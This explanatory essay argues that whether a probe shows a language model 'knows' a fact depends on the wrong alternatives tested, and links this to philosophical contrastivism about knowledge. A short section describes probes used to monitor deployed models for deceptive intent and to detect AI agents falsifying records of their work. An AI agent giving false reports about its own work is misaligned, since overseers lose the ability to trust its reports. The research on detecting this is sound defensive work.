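# Whether a neural network knows something depends on the alternatives tested

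## What is tested when a network is said to know something?

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers can test what it knows by asking it questions or by looking inside it. To look inside, they record the numbers the network computes while it processes sentences, and they train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from those numbers whether each sentence is true. Suppose a probe scores "Paris is in France" high and "Paris is in Japan" low, and sorts statements about several hundred other cities just as well. Someone may conclude from this that the network knows where Paris is.

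The test behind that conclusion compared "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Japan". A network that had learned only a loose link between Paris and western Europe could pass it, but might fail if the false statement were "Paris is in Belgium". If the false statement were about an invented city, such as "Tarvelle is in France", a probe could succeed by detecting whether the name was familiar to the network, and its success would not be evidence that the network knows where any city is.

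Real tests look much like this one. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built a set of statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", which later studies have reused. They wrote one true and one false statement for each city with more than 500,000 inhabitants. For the false statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", they drew countries at random, giving each country a probability equal to its share of the true statements. China has so many large cities that without this rule most statements ending in "China" would be true, and a probe could learn to detect the country's name instead of the truth. But the rule also makes Paris far more likely to be falsely placed in China or India than in Belgium, which has hardly any cities of that size.

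### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how a transformer, the dominant design, processes them. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that doesn't yet reflect the context. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to a token's vector, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can then carry information about the class. Finally, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. Given "To be or not to", it might assign the highest probability to "be". To produce a longer text, it appends a token and runs again on the result.

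An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer and one token position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. If each word of "The city of Paris is in France." is one token and the full stop is another, the sentence has 8 tokens, so the network computes 8 × 32 = 256 activations for it.

Researchers usually look for meaning in directions through this space of numbers, since a single number seldom has a clear meaning. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, gives a well-known example from Word2Vec, an older and much simpler network that has one fixed vector per word. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word is "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is a direction related to gender. A truth direction would similarly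 lead from false statements to true ones.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one account of why a network trained to predict text might learn to separate true statements from false ones. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, a network that separates the two will predict later tokens better. The paper's toy model, a one-layer transformer, memorised individual facts within a few training steps but took much longer to learn to separate true from false.

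### How researchers train and test a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give a typical recipe. They start from 1,594 labelled statements about cities, half of them true. The true statements are the positives, the examples that have the property in question, and the false ones are the negatives. They run each statement through the model and keep the activation at the final full stop, because by then the network has processed the whole sentence. At every layer they train a separate probe on 1,116 of the statements. The probe computes

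p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, and w is a list of 4,096 weights. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0, and the resulting w is the truth direction at that layer. The other 478 statements serve as the test. They are indispensable, because a probe with more weights than training examples can fit almost any labels, including random ones.

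Marks and Tegmark also use a simpler probe, and it makes the part played by the negatives easy to see. Its direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. Nothing else goes into it. If a researcher swaps the false statements for different ones, μ⁻ will generally move and the "truth direction" will move with it, although the network and the true statements have stayed the same.

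Poulis and colleagues found that, from layer 4 onwards, their city probes were almost perfect on the held-out statements. They also applied the same probes to negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Between layers 4 and 10, the probes got these almost exactly backwards, scoring false statements above true ones. The problem went away in the middle layers. A held-out score measures how well a probe does on new statements of the same kind, so a near-perfect score at layer 7 would not have revealed the failure on negated statements.

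A probe's high score can even come from the wording of the statements. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers only on the letters and words of each statement, without using a network. On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets these classifiers were near chance, so a probe that succeeds there is using information the network contributed. On statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" they reached accuracies of 0.97 to 0.99, so a high score from a probe trained and tested on such statements is weak evidence that the network contributed anything. Even when a probe does find information in the network, the network may not use it. For this reason, Millière and Buckner count decoding as only correlational evidence, and the accounts of representation they survey require that a system use the information as well as contain it.

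### Answers, probabilities and activations

A probe is only one way to test what a network knows. Researchers can also ask the model "Is Paris in France?" and take its answer. Or they can check whether the model gives "France" a higher probability than "Japan", or than "Belgium", after the words "The city of Paris is in". Some measures combine these two approaches, such as the one in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025). Its prompt asks whether a statement is correct (A) or incorrect (B), and the score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B.

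A language model's answers to prompts do not always agree with the probabilities it assigns to words. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) give the example of the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can check whether the model assigns "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word, or can quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Across six models and several tests of word prediction, plausibility and grammar, the direct probabilities generally did as well as the prompted judgments or better. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure when prompted is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

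McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, report a much wider gap, this time between answers and activations. They tested whether models can find analogies in texts. One task used 80 Latin sermons by Augustine of Hippo, in which an expert had marked phrases that echo each other in form, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened". The other used short stories, which counted as parallel if they illustrated the same proverb. In both tasks, the model or the probe had to rank candidates by whether they were parallel to a given passage. The score, mean average precision, is 1 if all the true parallels rank above the other candidates.

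A probe on the small open model Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.93 on the sermons. When the researchers asked the same model to rate each candidate from 0 to 10, it scored 0.18. On the stories, both methods scored about 0.35. McGovern and colleagues infer that the model encodes rhetorical structure but cannot use it when following an instruction.

The choice of wrong candidates weakens that inference. In the probe's test they came from elsewhere in the same sermon, whereas phrases that echo each other are usually close together. A ranker that used only the distance in tokens between two passages scored 0.98, beating the probe. The probe's activations came from a run over the entire sermon, so they may well carry information about position. The prompted model saw 20 candidates in random order, which was meant to remove that cue. The 0.93 and the 0.18 therefore come from different tests, which may explain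 some of the gap. The shuffled test is solvable, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.9 on it. The agreement on the stories is not very informative either, because the small model, when prompted, ranked a true parallel above a wrong candidate 49% of the time, which is what guessing would give.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compares all three kinds of evidence more tightly, using the same 1,200 trials for each. Qwen3-0.6B, another very small model, had to judge whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and a single change made the other half invalid. The model always answered YES, so it was right exactly half the time. Yet YES outscored NO by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the trials by that margin gave an AUROC of 0.887 (the chance that a random valid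 conclusion ranks above a random invalid one, with 0.5 for guessing). A probe reached 0.964. Most of the knowledge that seemed hidden was therefore already in the output probabilities, but the threshold for answering YES was badly placed. Correcting the threshold alone raised the model's accuracy to 81%.

Villuri and colleagues also varied the negatives. They trained a probe on activations from runs in which the model saw only the conclusion, without the premises needed to check it. When the invalid conclusions were simple negations, this probe still scored 0.933, presumably because negated sentences often sound implausible. When the invalid conclusions used the same words with the roles swapped, its score fell to 0.592, while a probe with access to the premises still scored 0.915. Only the second comparison gives much reason to think that the network was checking an inference.

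### Detectors built on probes

This question matters in practice because developers have begun to rely on probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes, a technique for finding out what a network encodes, came to be used to monitor Google's deployed models. Probes can flag deceptive intent, among other things, often earlier and with less compute than a classifier that reads the text.

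What such a detector responds to depends heavily on its training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight existing linear probes for truth, lies and deception, which differ most in the make-up of their training data. The new probe in *Did you lie?* (2026) again uses cities and countries. Its developers instructed models either to be honest or to lie, asked which country a famous city is in, and then asked a question of the form "did you lie in the last message?" They trained the probe on the activations at the yes-or-no reply. It remains to be tested how well a detector trained on lies about geography will recognise an agent's false report about its own work.

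A probe's high score does not settle whether a network knows something. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe that detects falsification in the records of AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) finds that simple measures of a model's confidence in its output detect hallucinations (falsehoods the model presents as fact) better than probes do in every model above 410 million parameters. However, the probes could raise a flag before the model had generated any text.

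People who install one of these detectors, or say that a model knows where Paris is, rely on a probe that separated one set of statements from another. Contrastivist philosophers think that knowledge itself involves a contrast, so that a person knows that Paris is in France rather than in Japan. Others would say that the alternatives affect only the evidence. Both groups can ask what a probe's success shows, given the negatives in its test.

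## What does it mean to know one thing rather than another?

Philosophers began to study contrasts because of puzzles about what people know. In the best-known puzzle, you are at a zoo, looking at striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras". You would normally say that you know they are zebras. If they are zebras, they are not mules painted to look like zebras. But do you know that they are not painted mules? You have not examined them, and a well-painted mule would look the same from where you stand.

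### Relevant alternatives

Dretske (1970), in *Epistemic Operators*, uses cases like this to argue against closure, the principle that if you know p, and you know that p entails q, then you know q. He thinks you can know that the animals are zebras without knowing that they are not painted mules.

Dretske accepts that knowledge extends to many consequences of what one knows. Someone who knows that Bill and Susan married each other also knows that Susan got married. The exceptions that matter most to him are what he calls contrast consequences. If a wall is red, for example, it follows that it is not a white wall lit to look red. A sceptic can find a consequence like this for almost any belief by choosing something incompatible with the belief and adding a condition under which it would look the same. The sceptic then argues that because you do not know the wall isn't a cleverly lit white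 one, you do not know that it is red. The usual reply, which Dretske associates with G. E. Moore, is that you do know the wall is red, so you know that it isn't a white one in red light. Both arguments rely on closure, and Dretske rejects both.

*Tell Me Something I Don't Know*, an introductory book, explains how this fits Dretske's account of perception. An experience gives you knowledge if you would not have had that experience were your belief false. If there were no zebra in front of you, there would normally be some other zoo animal or nothing, and your experience would be different. But if there were a painted mule, your experience would be the same. Your experience therefore supports "that is a zebra" in a way it does not support "that is not a painted mule".

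Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, shows that whether a person knows something can also depend on their surroundings. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son and points out a barn. He has excellent eyesight and time to look, and the object is a barn. Now suppose that, unknown to Henry, the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. He has not come across one yet, but he would have mistaken it for a barn. Most people who hear this no longer want to say that Henry knows the object is a barn, even though his belief is true, his evidence is the same, and a real barn caused the belief.

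On Goldman's explanation, a person knows p only if they can tell the actual situation apart from any relevant situation in which p is false. A facade was always possible, but the facades in the district make that possibility relevant. He notes that English once used "know" this way, as in Hamlet's claim to know a hawk from a handsaw. To decide whether someone knows, he asks what the person would have believed in the alternative situation. Suppose Sam sees Judy and correctly thinks she is Judy. If he would also have mistaken her twin Trudy for Judy, and Trudy is a relevant alternative, he doesn't know that he is seeing Judy.

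It is hard to say which alternatives are relevant. Goldman asks whether a facade would be a relevant possibility if the only facades were in Sweden. He is inclined to think that the meaning of "know" does not settle this, and that a speaker who has just discussed Descartes's evil demon may take more possibilities seriously than others do.

In 1996 David Lewis made the role of the speaker explicit. *From Contextualism to Contrastivism* (Schaffer 2004) quotes and restates his rule that "S knows that p" is true in a context if S's evidence eliminates every relevant possibility in which p is false. Lewis proposed seven rules for relevance. What is actually the case is always relevant, as is anything the subject believes or ought to believe, anything the speaker is attending to, and anything that closely resembles these. Speakers may normally ignore failures of reliable processes, errors in sampling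 and in inferring explanations, and whatever people conventionally ignore. Schaffer thinks these are rules of thumb with unclear terms and known counterexamples, and he prefers to put the alternatives into the knowledge relation itself.

### A third place in the relation

Mikey can tell Coke from Sprite but not from Pepsi, and he is drinking Coke. Does he know that it is Coke? Schaffer thinks the question is incomplete. On the traditional view, knowledge is a relation between two things, a subject s and a proposition p, written Ksp. Schaffer's view, contrastivism, adds a third:

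Kspq: s knows that p rather than q.

Mikey knows that the drink is Coke rather than Sprite, but not that it is Coke rather than Pepsi. The contrast q can also cover several alternatives at once. Schaffer means the form "s knows that p rather than q" to suit most theories of knowledge. On his own account, s knows that p rather than q when p is true, s has conclusive evidence that p rather than q, and s is certain that p rather than q because of that evidence.

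Lewis could also explain Mikey's case. As a contextualist, he thought "knows" stands for different relations in different conversations, somewhat as "I" stands for different people depending on the speaker. "Mikey knows that the drink is Coke" would be true in a conversation about Coke and Sprite, but false in one about Coke and Pepsi. Schaffer thinks "knows" always stands for the same relation and only the contrast varies, as with the verb "prefers". Fan (2023) illustrates the comparison with someone who prefers ice cream to pretzels but not to cinnamon rolls. Whether "I prefer ice cream" is true depends on what else is on offer, although "prefer" means the same throughout.

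Lewis told Schaffer, "The only thing we disagree about is whether we disagree." Schaffer's best answer concerns how people keep track of what someone has found out. Mikey can rule out that the drink is Sprite, but not that it is Pepsi. For the contextualist, "Mikey knows that the drink is Coke" is false once Pepsi comes up, so the sentence no longer records that he ruled out Sprite. Schaffer compares this to scoring a baseball game in which the meaning of "run" changes every inning. Stating the contrast lets us record both that Mikey knows the drink is Coke rather than Sprite and that he doesn't know it is Coke rather than Pepsi. Schaffer also thinks that "Holmes knows that Mary stole the bicycle rather than the wagon" shifts much less between contexts than "Holmes knows that Mary stole the bicycle". If the variation came from the word "knows", he argues, both sentences should shift equally.

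He gives five linguistic reasons for thinking that a contrast is there even when nobody mentions it:

- **Explicit forms.** People do say "knows that p rather than q", and they say "knows what Mary stole", which brings in a set of possible answers.
- **Binding.** "On every test, Mikey knows that the drink is Coke" can mean that he knows it rather than Sprite on one test and rather than Pepsi on the next.
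- **Ellipsis.** If Holmes knows that Mary stole the bicycle rather than the wagon, "and Watson does too" gives Watson knowledge with the same contrast.
- **Focus.** To know that Clyde *sold* his typewriter to Alex, one must rule out that he lent it or gave it away. To know that he sold it to *Alex*, one must rule out other buyers.
- **Surface paradox.** It seems right to say that Mikey knows the drink is Coke, and also that he doesn't. With different contrasts, both can be true.

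The examples in these arguments can be explained in other ways. Jason Stanley suggested to Schaffer that the phrase "the drink" is what varies from test to test in the binding example. Schaffer replied that the effect remains if the drink has a name, as in "Mikey knows that Sam is Coke". Baumann's *Epistemic Contrastivism* (2017) cites a detailed critique of all five arguments by Rickless.

Schaffer also connects contrasts with inquiry. He treats every question as multiple-choice. For example, "Is it Coke or Sprite?" offers two answers, and someone who can pick the right one knows the answer. An investigation is a series of such questions, and we use "knows" to keep track of which ones the investigator can answer. Baumann notes that not everyone agrees that all questions are multiple-choice. Even if they are, he adds, it is not obvious that knowing an answer must have the same structure as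 the question.

On Schaffer's account, Moore knows that he has hands rather than stumps, because he can see them, but he doesn't know that he has hands rather than images of hands fed to a brain in a vat. The sceptic is therefore right about the vat but wrong to infer that Moore doesn't know he has hands rather than stumps. A contextualist who keeps closure has to say that in ordinary conversation Moore knows he is not a brain in a vat, and that in a philosophy class he doesn't even know he has hands. Schaffer avoids both claims. Baumann objects that common sense seems to claim more than Schaffer allows, since most people would say that they know they have hands without specifying an alternative.

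### Do people's judgements change with the contrast?

Arguments about "knows" often rely on what ordinary speakers would say, and philosophers have guessed wrong about this before. They expected people to say that a woman knows her bank will be open on Saturday when little depends on it, but not when a lot depends on it and someone mentions that banks change their hours. *Contrastive Knowledge Surveyed* (Schaffer and Knobe, 2012) reviews several surveys that found almost no such shift. In one of them, agreement that she knows averaged 5.33 on a seven-point scale when the stakes were low and nobody mentioned a change of hours, and it was still 4.60 when the stakes were high and somebody did.

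Schaffer and Knobe therefore tested contrasts directly. They asked people in a shopping mall in Canberra to read a story in which Peter steals rubies from a jewellery shop's safe. Mary, the detective, knows that there was a theft, has found Peter's fingerprints on the safe, and has seen him on video forcing it open. She has no other information, so she can rule out other thieves but not other loot. Each participant then rated one statement from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

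| What differed between the two groups | Participants | Mean when the contrast was another thief | Mean when the contrast was other loot |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit "rather than anyone else" or "rather than anything else" | 100 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| "Mary knows who stole the rubies" or "Mary knows what Peter stole" | 200 | 4.91 | 2.62 |
| The question everyone in the story was asking | 200 | 5.24 | 2.97 |

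The third study is the most informative, because both groups rated the same sentence, "Mary now knows that Peter stole the rubies." The stories differed only in whether people in them wanted to know who stole the rubies or what Peter stole. In the second study, the statements are about different things, so someone who thinks knowledge is a two-place relation can easily say that Mary knows one and not the other.

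Someone who thinks the truth of the sentence stays the same could still explain the third result. Perhaps Mary knows in both cases, but when the question is what Peter stole, the sentence wrongly suggests that she has ruled out other loot. Schaffer and Knobe reply that a misleading suggestion does not usually make people disagree. If Ben says without evidence that Carl is in Mexico, and Carl is there, listeners may have doubts about Ben but will not call the statement false. Or perhaps Mary doesn't know in either case, and readers thinking about the thief pay little attention to "the rubies", just as people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's.

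Schaffer and Knobe answer this second proposal with two new versions of the bank story. In both, Hannah was at the bank on a Saturday two weeks ago and expects it to be open tomorrow. In the first, her friend agrees. In the second, the friend says that her brother once got into trouble when his bank changed its hours, and asks Hannah to imagine finding the door locked. Among 200 people, mean agreement that Hannah knows was 5.54 in the first version and 3.05 in the second. Nothing in the story draws attention away from part of the sentence, so inattention probably doesn't explain the difference. But the story about the brother is also a reason to think that banks change their hours, so readers may have agreed less because Hannah's evidence seemed weaker to them, although Schaffer and Knobe told them that she was as confident as before.

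The surveys show that judgements about knowledge shift with the question at hand, but they do not settle why. Baumann reports that later experimental work has not brought agreement. Mikkel Gerken argues that the judgements showing this effect are false positives, in which people credit someone with knowledge the person lacks. Volpe (2020), in *A Contrastivist Response to Gerken's Arguments for False Positives*, replies that one of Gerken's arguments begs the question by assuming that knowing p rather than q always requires some related ordinary knowledge, which contrastivists deny.

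### Can two-place knowledge explain the same cases?

Schaffer also has an argument that does not depend on surveys. Tweedt (2018) illustrates it with a goldfinch in *Solving the Problem of Nearly Convergent Knowledge*. Almost anyone can tell whether the bird is a goldfinch or a raven, but it may take an ornithologist to tell whether it is a goldfinch or a canary. If knowledge is a two-place relation between a knower and a proposition, the answer to both questions seems to be the same proposition, that the bird is a goldfinch. Anyone who knew the answer to the easy question would then know the answer to the hard one. Schaffer calls this the problem of convergent knowledge.

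Jesper Kallestrup replied in 2009 that the answers are different, since one is "it is a goldfinch and not a raven" and the other is "it is a goldfinch and not a canary". Jespersen (2008), in *Knowing that p rather than q*, had also proposed reading "p rather than q" as "p and not q". Schaffer responds that the two answers still nearly converge. Someone who knows that the bird is a goldfinch and not a raven can infer that it is a goldfinch and, because goldfinches are not canaries, that it is not a canary. A beginner could thus answer the ornithologist's question by logic alone.

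Tweedt uses a conditional instead. The beginner knows that if the bird is a goldfinch or a raven, it is a goldfinch. To know this, she only has to rule out a raven, and she cannot infer from it that if the bird is a goldfinch or a canary, it is a goldfinch. Tweedt suggests that people answer simply "It's a goldfinch" because the question already contains the rest of the conditional. In *Epistemic Contrastivism*, Baumann attributes a similar conditional reading to René van Woudenberg, who defends two-place knowledge against Schaffer.

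This blocks the inference, but it leaves the beginner knowing very little. If she knew outright that the bird was a goldfinch, she could infer both conditionals. So if she doesn't know the one about canaries, she doesn't know that the bird is a goldfinch. Morton and Karjalainen (2008), in *Contrastivity and Indistinguishability*, think that contrastive knowledge is more than knowledge of a conditional. Suppose Sally knows that if burglars come in by the window or the door, they will choose the window. She might know this without having any idea that burglars are coming. They think that someone who knows that burglars will come in by the window rather than the door has a kind of knowledge that they will come in by the window.

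Tweedt objects that contrastivism makes some disagreements disappear. Suppose I think a bird is a goldfinch, and an expert says it might be an exotic canary. If I knew only that it is a goldfinch rather than a raven, the expert has not challenged anything I know. Yet surely I should reconsider. A contrastivist can reply that the expert's remark gives me no reason to think the bird might be a raven, so I should keep that knowledge. I should instead reconsider my belief that it is a goldfinch. This reply works best if belief, unlike knowledge, needs no contrast, which Morton and Karjalainen think is usually true.

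*Reducing Contrastive Knowledge* represents Schaffer's three-place knowledge relation in a logic that covers questions as well as statements, and argues that the three-place operator is reducible there. If that is right, a theorist can use contrasts without treating them as a basic part of knowledge.

### Missing contrasts and easy ones

Baumann (2008) argues in *Contrastivism rather than Something Else?* that a contrastive account of some type of knowledge is plausible only if there are many cases in which a person knows p rather than q but doesn't know p rather than r. Perceptual knowledge meets this condition, but knowledge of simple arithmetic doesn't, since it is hard to imagine someone who knows that 2 + 2 is 4 rather than 40 but not that it is 4 rather than 5. The same goes for knowing that everything is identical with itself, or that vixens are female foxes. One could always use "not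 p" as the contrast, but then the contrast would add nothing.

In harder arithmetic, what someone knows can depend on the alternative. Someone who has checked only the last digit may know that 17 × 24 is 408 rather than 407 without knowing that it is 408 rather than 398. Baumann allows that contrasts might make sense for difficult mathematics. He concludes that contrastivism fits knowledge that depends on telling things apart, but that nobody has shown that all knowledge depends on this.

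Other critics object that contrasts make knowledge too easy to get. Someone who knows almost nothing about Mongolia could know that its capital is Ulan Bator rather than Vatican City. Schaffer accepts this because some questions are easy. Kelly Becker raises a related problem about lucky questions. Henry, surrounded by barn facades, would know that he is looking at a barn rather than a farmhouse, although he is right about the barn only by luck. The contrastivist can reply that Henry doesn't know it is a barn rather than a facade, and that this was what troubled people about the case.

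Baumann's example of Sue is harder to answer. Sue is looking at a dachshund. She can tell small dogs from cats, but she can't tell a dachshund from a terrier. By Schaffer's standard, she may know that it is a dachshund rather than a cat, but that sounds wrong. She seems to know only that it is some small dog rather than a cat. Baumann would also require that, when we say someone knows p rather than q, we settle which look-alikes of p and of q could defeat the claim. The account would then need more than one contrast and lose much of its simplicity.

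The same objection applies to Mikey. If he cannot tell Coke from Pepsi, why say he knows the drink is Coke rather than Sprite, and not just that it is some cola rather than Sprite? If he believes it is Coke, that belief must have some source. He may have trusted the person who asked "Coke or Sprite?", but then he has learned from the question that the drink is one of the two, and he can rule out Sprite and infer, in the ordinary two-place way, that it is Coke. Schaffer replies that a subject may be unaware of the question or may not trust the person who asks it, but this leaves open what Mikey's belief that it is Coke is based on.

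Baumann also describes a case in which the contrast does not seem to change. On her way to work, a meteorologist sees dark clouds and tells a friend to expect rain. It does rain later, and it seems right to say that she knew it would. But an hour after the conversation, when a colleague at the weather laboratory asks whether she knows yet if it will rain, she says no because she has not finished her checks. Both conversations are about rain, but the standard of evidence differs. Schaffer anticipates this kind of case. In his view, every standard corresponds to a set of alternatives, since a stricter standard requires one to rule out more remote possibilities. Stricter standards would then be larger contrasts, though nobody in the example has named the alternatives.

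Contrastivists normally assume that p and q cannot both be true. *Epistemic Contrastivism* cites a 2013 paper by Rourke that offers a counterexample in which they can. In a case of this kind, someone might ask whether Mary took the bicycle or the wagon, and Holmes sees her riding the bicycle. He can now answer, but he has not ruled out that she took the wagon as well, so he came to know the answer without eliminating the alternative. A contrastivist could take the question to mean "only the bicycle or only the wagon", but then Holmes doesn't know the answer, even though he seems to know that she took the bicycle.

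### Putting contrasts together

If knowledge involves a contrast, closure needs new rules. Schaffer accepts these two:

- If p₁ entails p₂, then someone who knows p₁ rather than q knows p₂ rather than q.
- If q₂ entails q₁, then someone who knows p rather than q₁ knows p rather than q₂.

By the second rule, anyone who knows that a drink is Coke rather than Sprite or lemonade knows that it is Coke rather than Sprite. Schaffer rejects the reverse, which would let Mikey go from knowing that his drink is Coke rather than Sprite to knowing that it is Coke rather than Sprite or Pepsi. He also rejects any rule that lets one contrast replace another, because Moore could then go from knowing that he has hands rather than stumps to knowing that he has hands rather than vat-images. The first rule oddly implies that Moore knows that he is not a brain in a vat rather than that he has stumps. Schaffer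 thinks this is harmless, since Moore needs only evidence against stumps to know it.

Suppose someone knows p rather than q₁ and also knows p rather than q₂. If knowing requires evidence that eliminates the contrast, she also knows p rather than either, provided she is certain of this combined claim on the basis of her evidence. Her evidence rules out every possibility in which q₁ is true and every possibility in which q₂ is true, so it rules out every possibility in which at least one of them is true, and she doesn't need to investigate further.

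If knowledge doesn't require conclusive evidence, someone can know p rather than each of several alternatives without knowing p rather than all of them together. Suppose there are 20 alternatives to p, all incompatible with one another, and p is 20 times as probable as each. Compared with any one of them, p has a probability of 20/21, or about 95%. Compared with all 20 together, its probability is 20/40, or 50%. Someone who counts 95% as enough for knowledge would have to say that she knows p rather than each alternative, but not p rather than all 20 together.

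Much ordinary evidence is of this weaker sort. Morton, in *Contrastive Knowledge*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads five times in twelve tosses. A fair coin is about 6.6 times as likely to produce that sequence as a coin with a 70% chance of heads, but only about 1.3 times as likely as a coin with a 55% chance. The tosses are therefore good evidence that the coin is fair rather than heavily biased towards heads, but poor evidence that it is fair rather than slightly biased.

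Schaffer can keep the inference because he requires conclusive evidence, but only by narrowing the contrasts. In a footnote he explains that "stumps" covers only situations where Moore is awake and perceiving accurately, so that stumps would be apparent to him. By the same reasoning, "Sprite" would have to leave out Sprite that someone has doctored to taste like Coke. So the question of which possibilities count, which troubled Goldman and Lewis, comes up again within the contrast. Schaffer admits that "rather than" sentences still depend somewhat on context. The rules are also in dispute. Baumann lists a critique by Christoph Kelp and later work by Michael Hughes on whether they can be repaired.

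### A milder version

For each possible situation, Morton and Karjalainen start with the set of others that a person cannot distinguish from it. The set depends on the attitude in question, because someone may be able to imagine a difference that no available evidence would reveal. Stating knowledge as a contrast shows how precise it is. For example, someone who looks at a window ledge may learn that it is one metre long rather than two, but not that it is one metre long rather than 101 centimetres.

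Morton and Karjalainen write the contrast as a set of possibilities, P, that includes the known proposition p. Deduction extends a person's knowledge only to conclusions that concern the possibilities in P. If you know that you have hands, and P contains the things that might be at the ends of your arms, such as hands, stumps or claws, you can infer that you do not have stumps, but you cannot infer that you are not a brain in a vat, because P doesn't include that possibility. They leave the problem of combining premises that have different sets to later, more technical work, so they do not settle the general form of the question about q₁ and q₂.

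They find contrasts most useful when the person describing a mind draws distinctions that the mind itself does not. Reilu, a sniffer dog at Helsinki airport, reacts differently to cocaine and to plastic explosive, but reacts the same way to cocaine and to a synthetic drug that smells like it. Her handler can say that she believes a suitcase contains cocaine rather than explosive, but would be wrong to say that she believes it contains cocaine rather than the synthetic drug, because she does not distinguish between the two drugs.

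Morton calls his own version "fairly mild", because it allows that people can also think about knowledge without a contrast. He argues that we say someone knows something to describe a link between that person and the world that explains what the person does, and that contrasts describe the limits of the link. A cat can tell that a mouse is straight ahead rather than ten degrees to the left, but not that it is straight ahead rather than half a degree to the left. He also thinks that a single contrast means little by itself. Shakespeare knew that London was in England rather than in France, and also rather than in Spain or Italy, because he could place cities about that accurately. Morton says we should suspect that a claim to knowledge is false if we cannot find a systematic pattern of contrasts that hold and contrasts that fail.

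## How is knowledge scored against a set of wrong answers?

Anyone who scores a language model's knowledge has to decide which wrong answers the right one must beat. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) gave models sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and ranked about 21,000 words by the probability the model assigned to each in the gap. By their definition, a model knows the fact if the true word, "Florence", ranks first. Most of the other words are not places and are unlikely to outrank it, so the result usually depends on whether a few other cities do.

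### The share of pairs in the right order

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, think that a model's top answer is a poor guide to what it knows. The answer can change with the wording of the question, and a model that answers "NYC" may not treat "New York City" as correct. They look instead at how the model ranks all the candidate answers. For the question "What is the capital of France?", let C be the set of correct answers, such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris", and let W be the set of wrong answers of the same type, here the names of other cities. A scoring function S uses the model in some way to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge for question q is then

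K(q) = (number of pairs with S(q, c) > S(q, w)) / (|C| × |W|),

where each pair combines a correct answer c with a wrong answer w. In words, K is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If a question has several wordings, K for the fact is the average over them. A model has perfect knowledge of the fact if it ranks every pair correctly.

This definition is contrastive because K has no value without wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues dropped about 8% of their questions because every answer they had collected was correct. Each pair tests whether the model can tell Paris from one alternative, much like Schaffer's "p rather than q". But a pair counts in the model's favor even if the correct answer scores only slightly higher, whereas Schaffer requires conclusive evidence. The definition also leaves out related facts, so a model could score perfectly on the capital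 of France without being able to say which country Paris is in.

The wrong answers must be of the right type, so a model gets no credit for ranking "Paris" above "#%". Gekhman and colleagues call every answer of the right type plausible, so Lima counts as a plausible capital of Australia even though few models would generate it.

K also depends on the scoring function. Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's output probabilities. One external score is the probability that the model generates the answer. Another, P(True), is the probability that the model, when asked, calls a proposed answer correct. Their internal score comes from a probe on the model's activations. If the internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external one, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

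In one example, Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, was asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
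| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Matching each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and only the probe ranks every pair correctly. If the researchers had compared only "Volvo" with "BMW engines", all three scores would have ranked the two answers correctly.

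### How easy wrong answers hide a failure

Studies of probes often report AUROC, which is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, one lowers a threshold from the highest score to the lowest and plots the share of positives above it against the share of negatives above it. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half:

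AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (number of positives × number of negatives),

where a win is a pair in which the positive scores higher.

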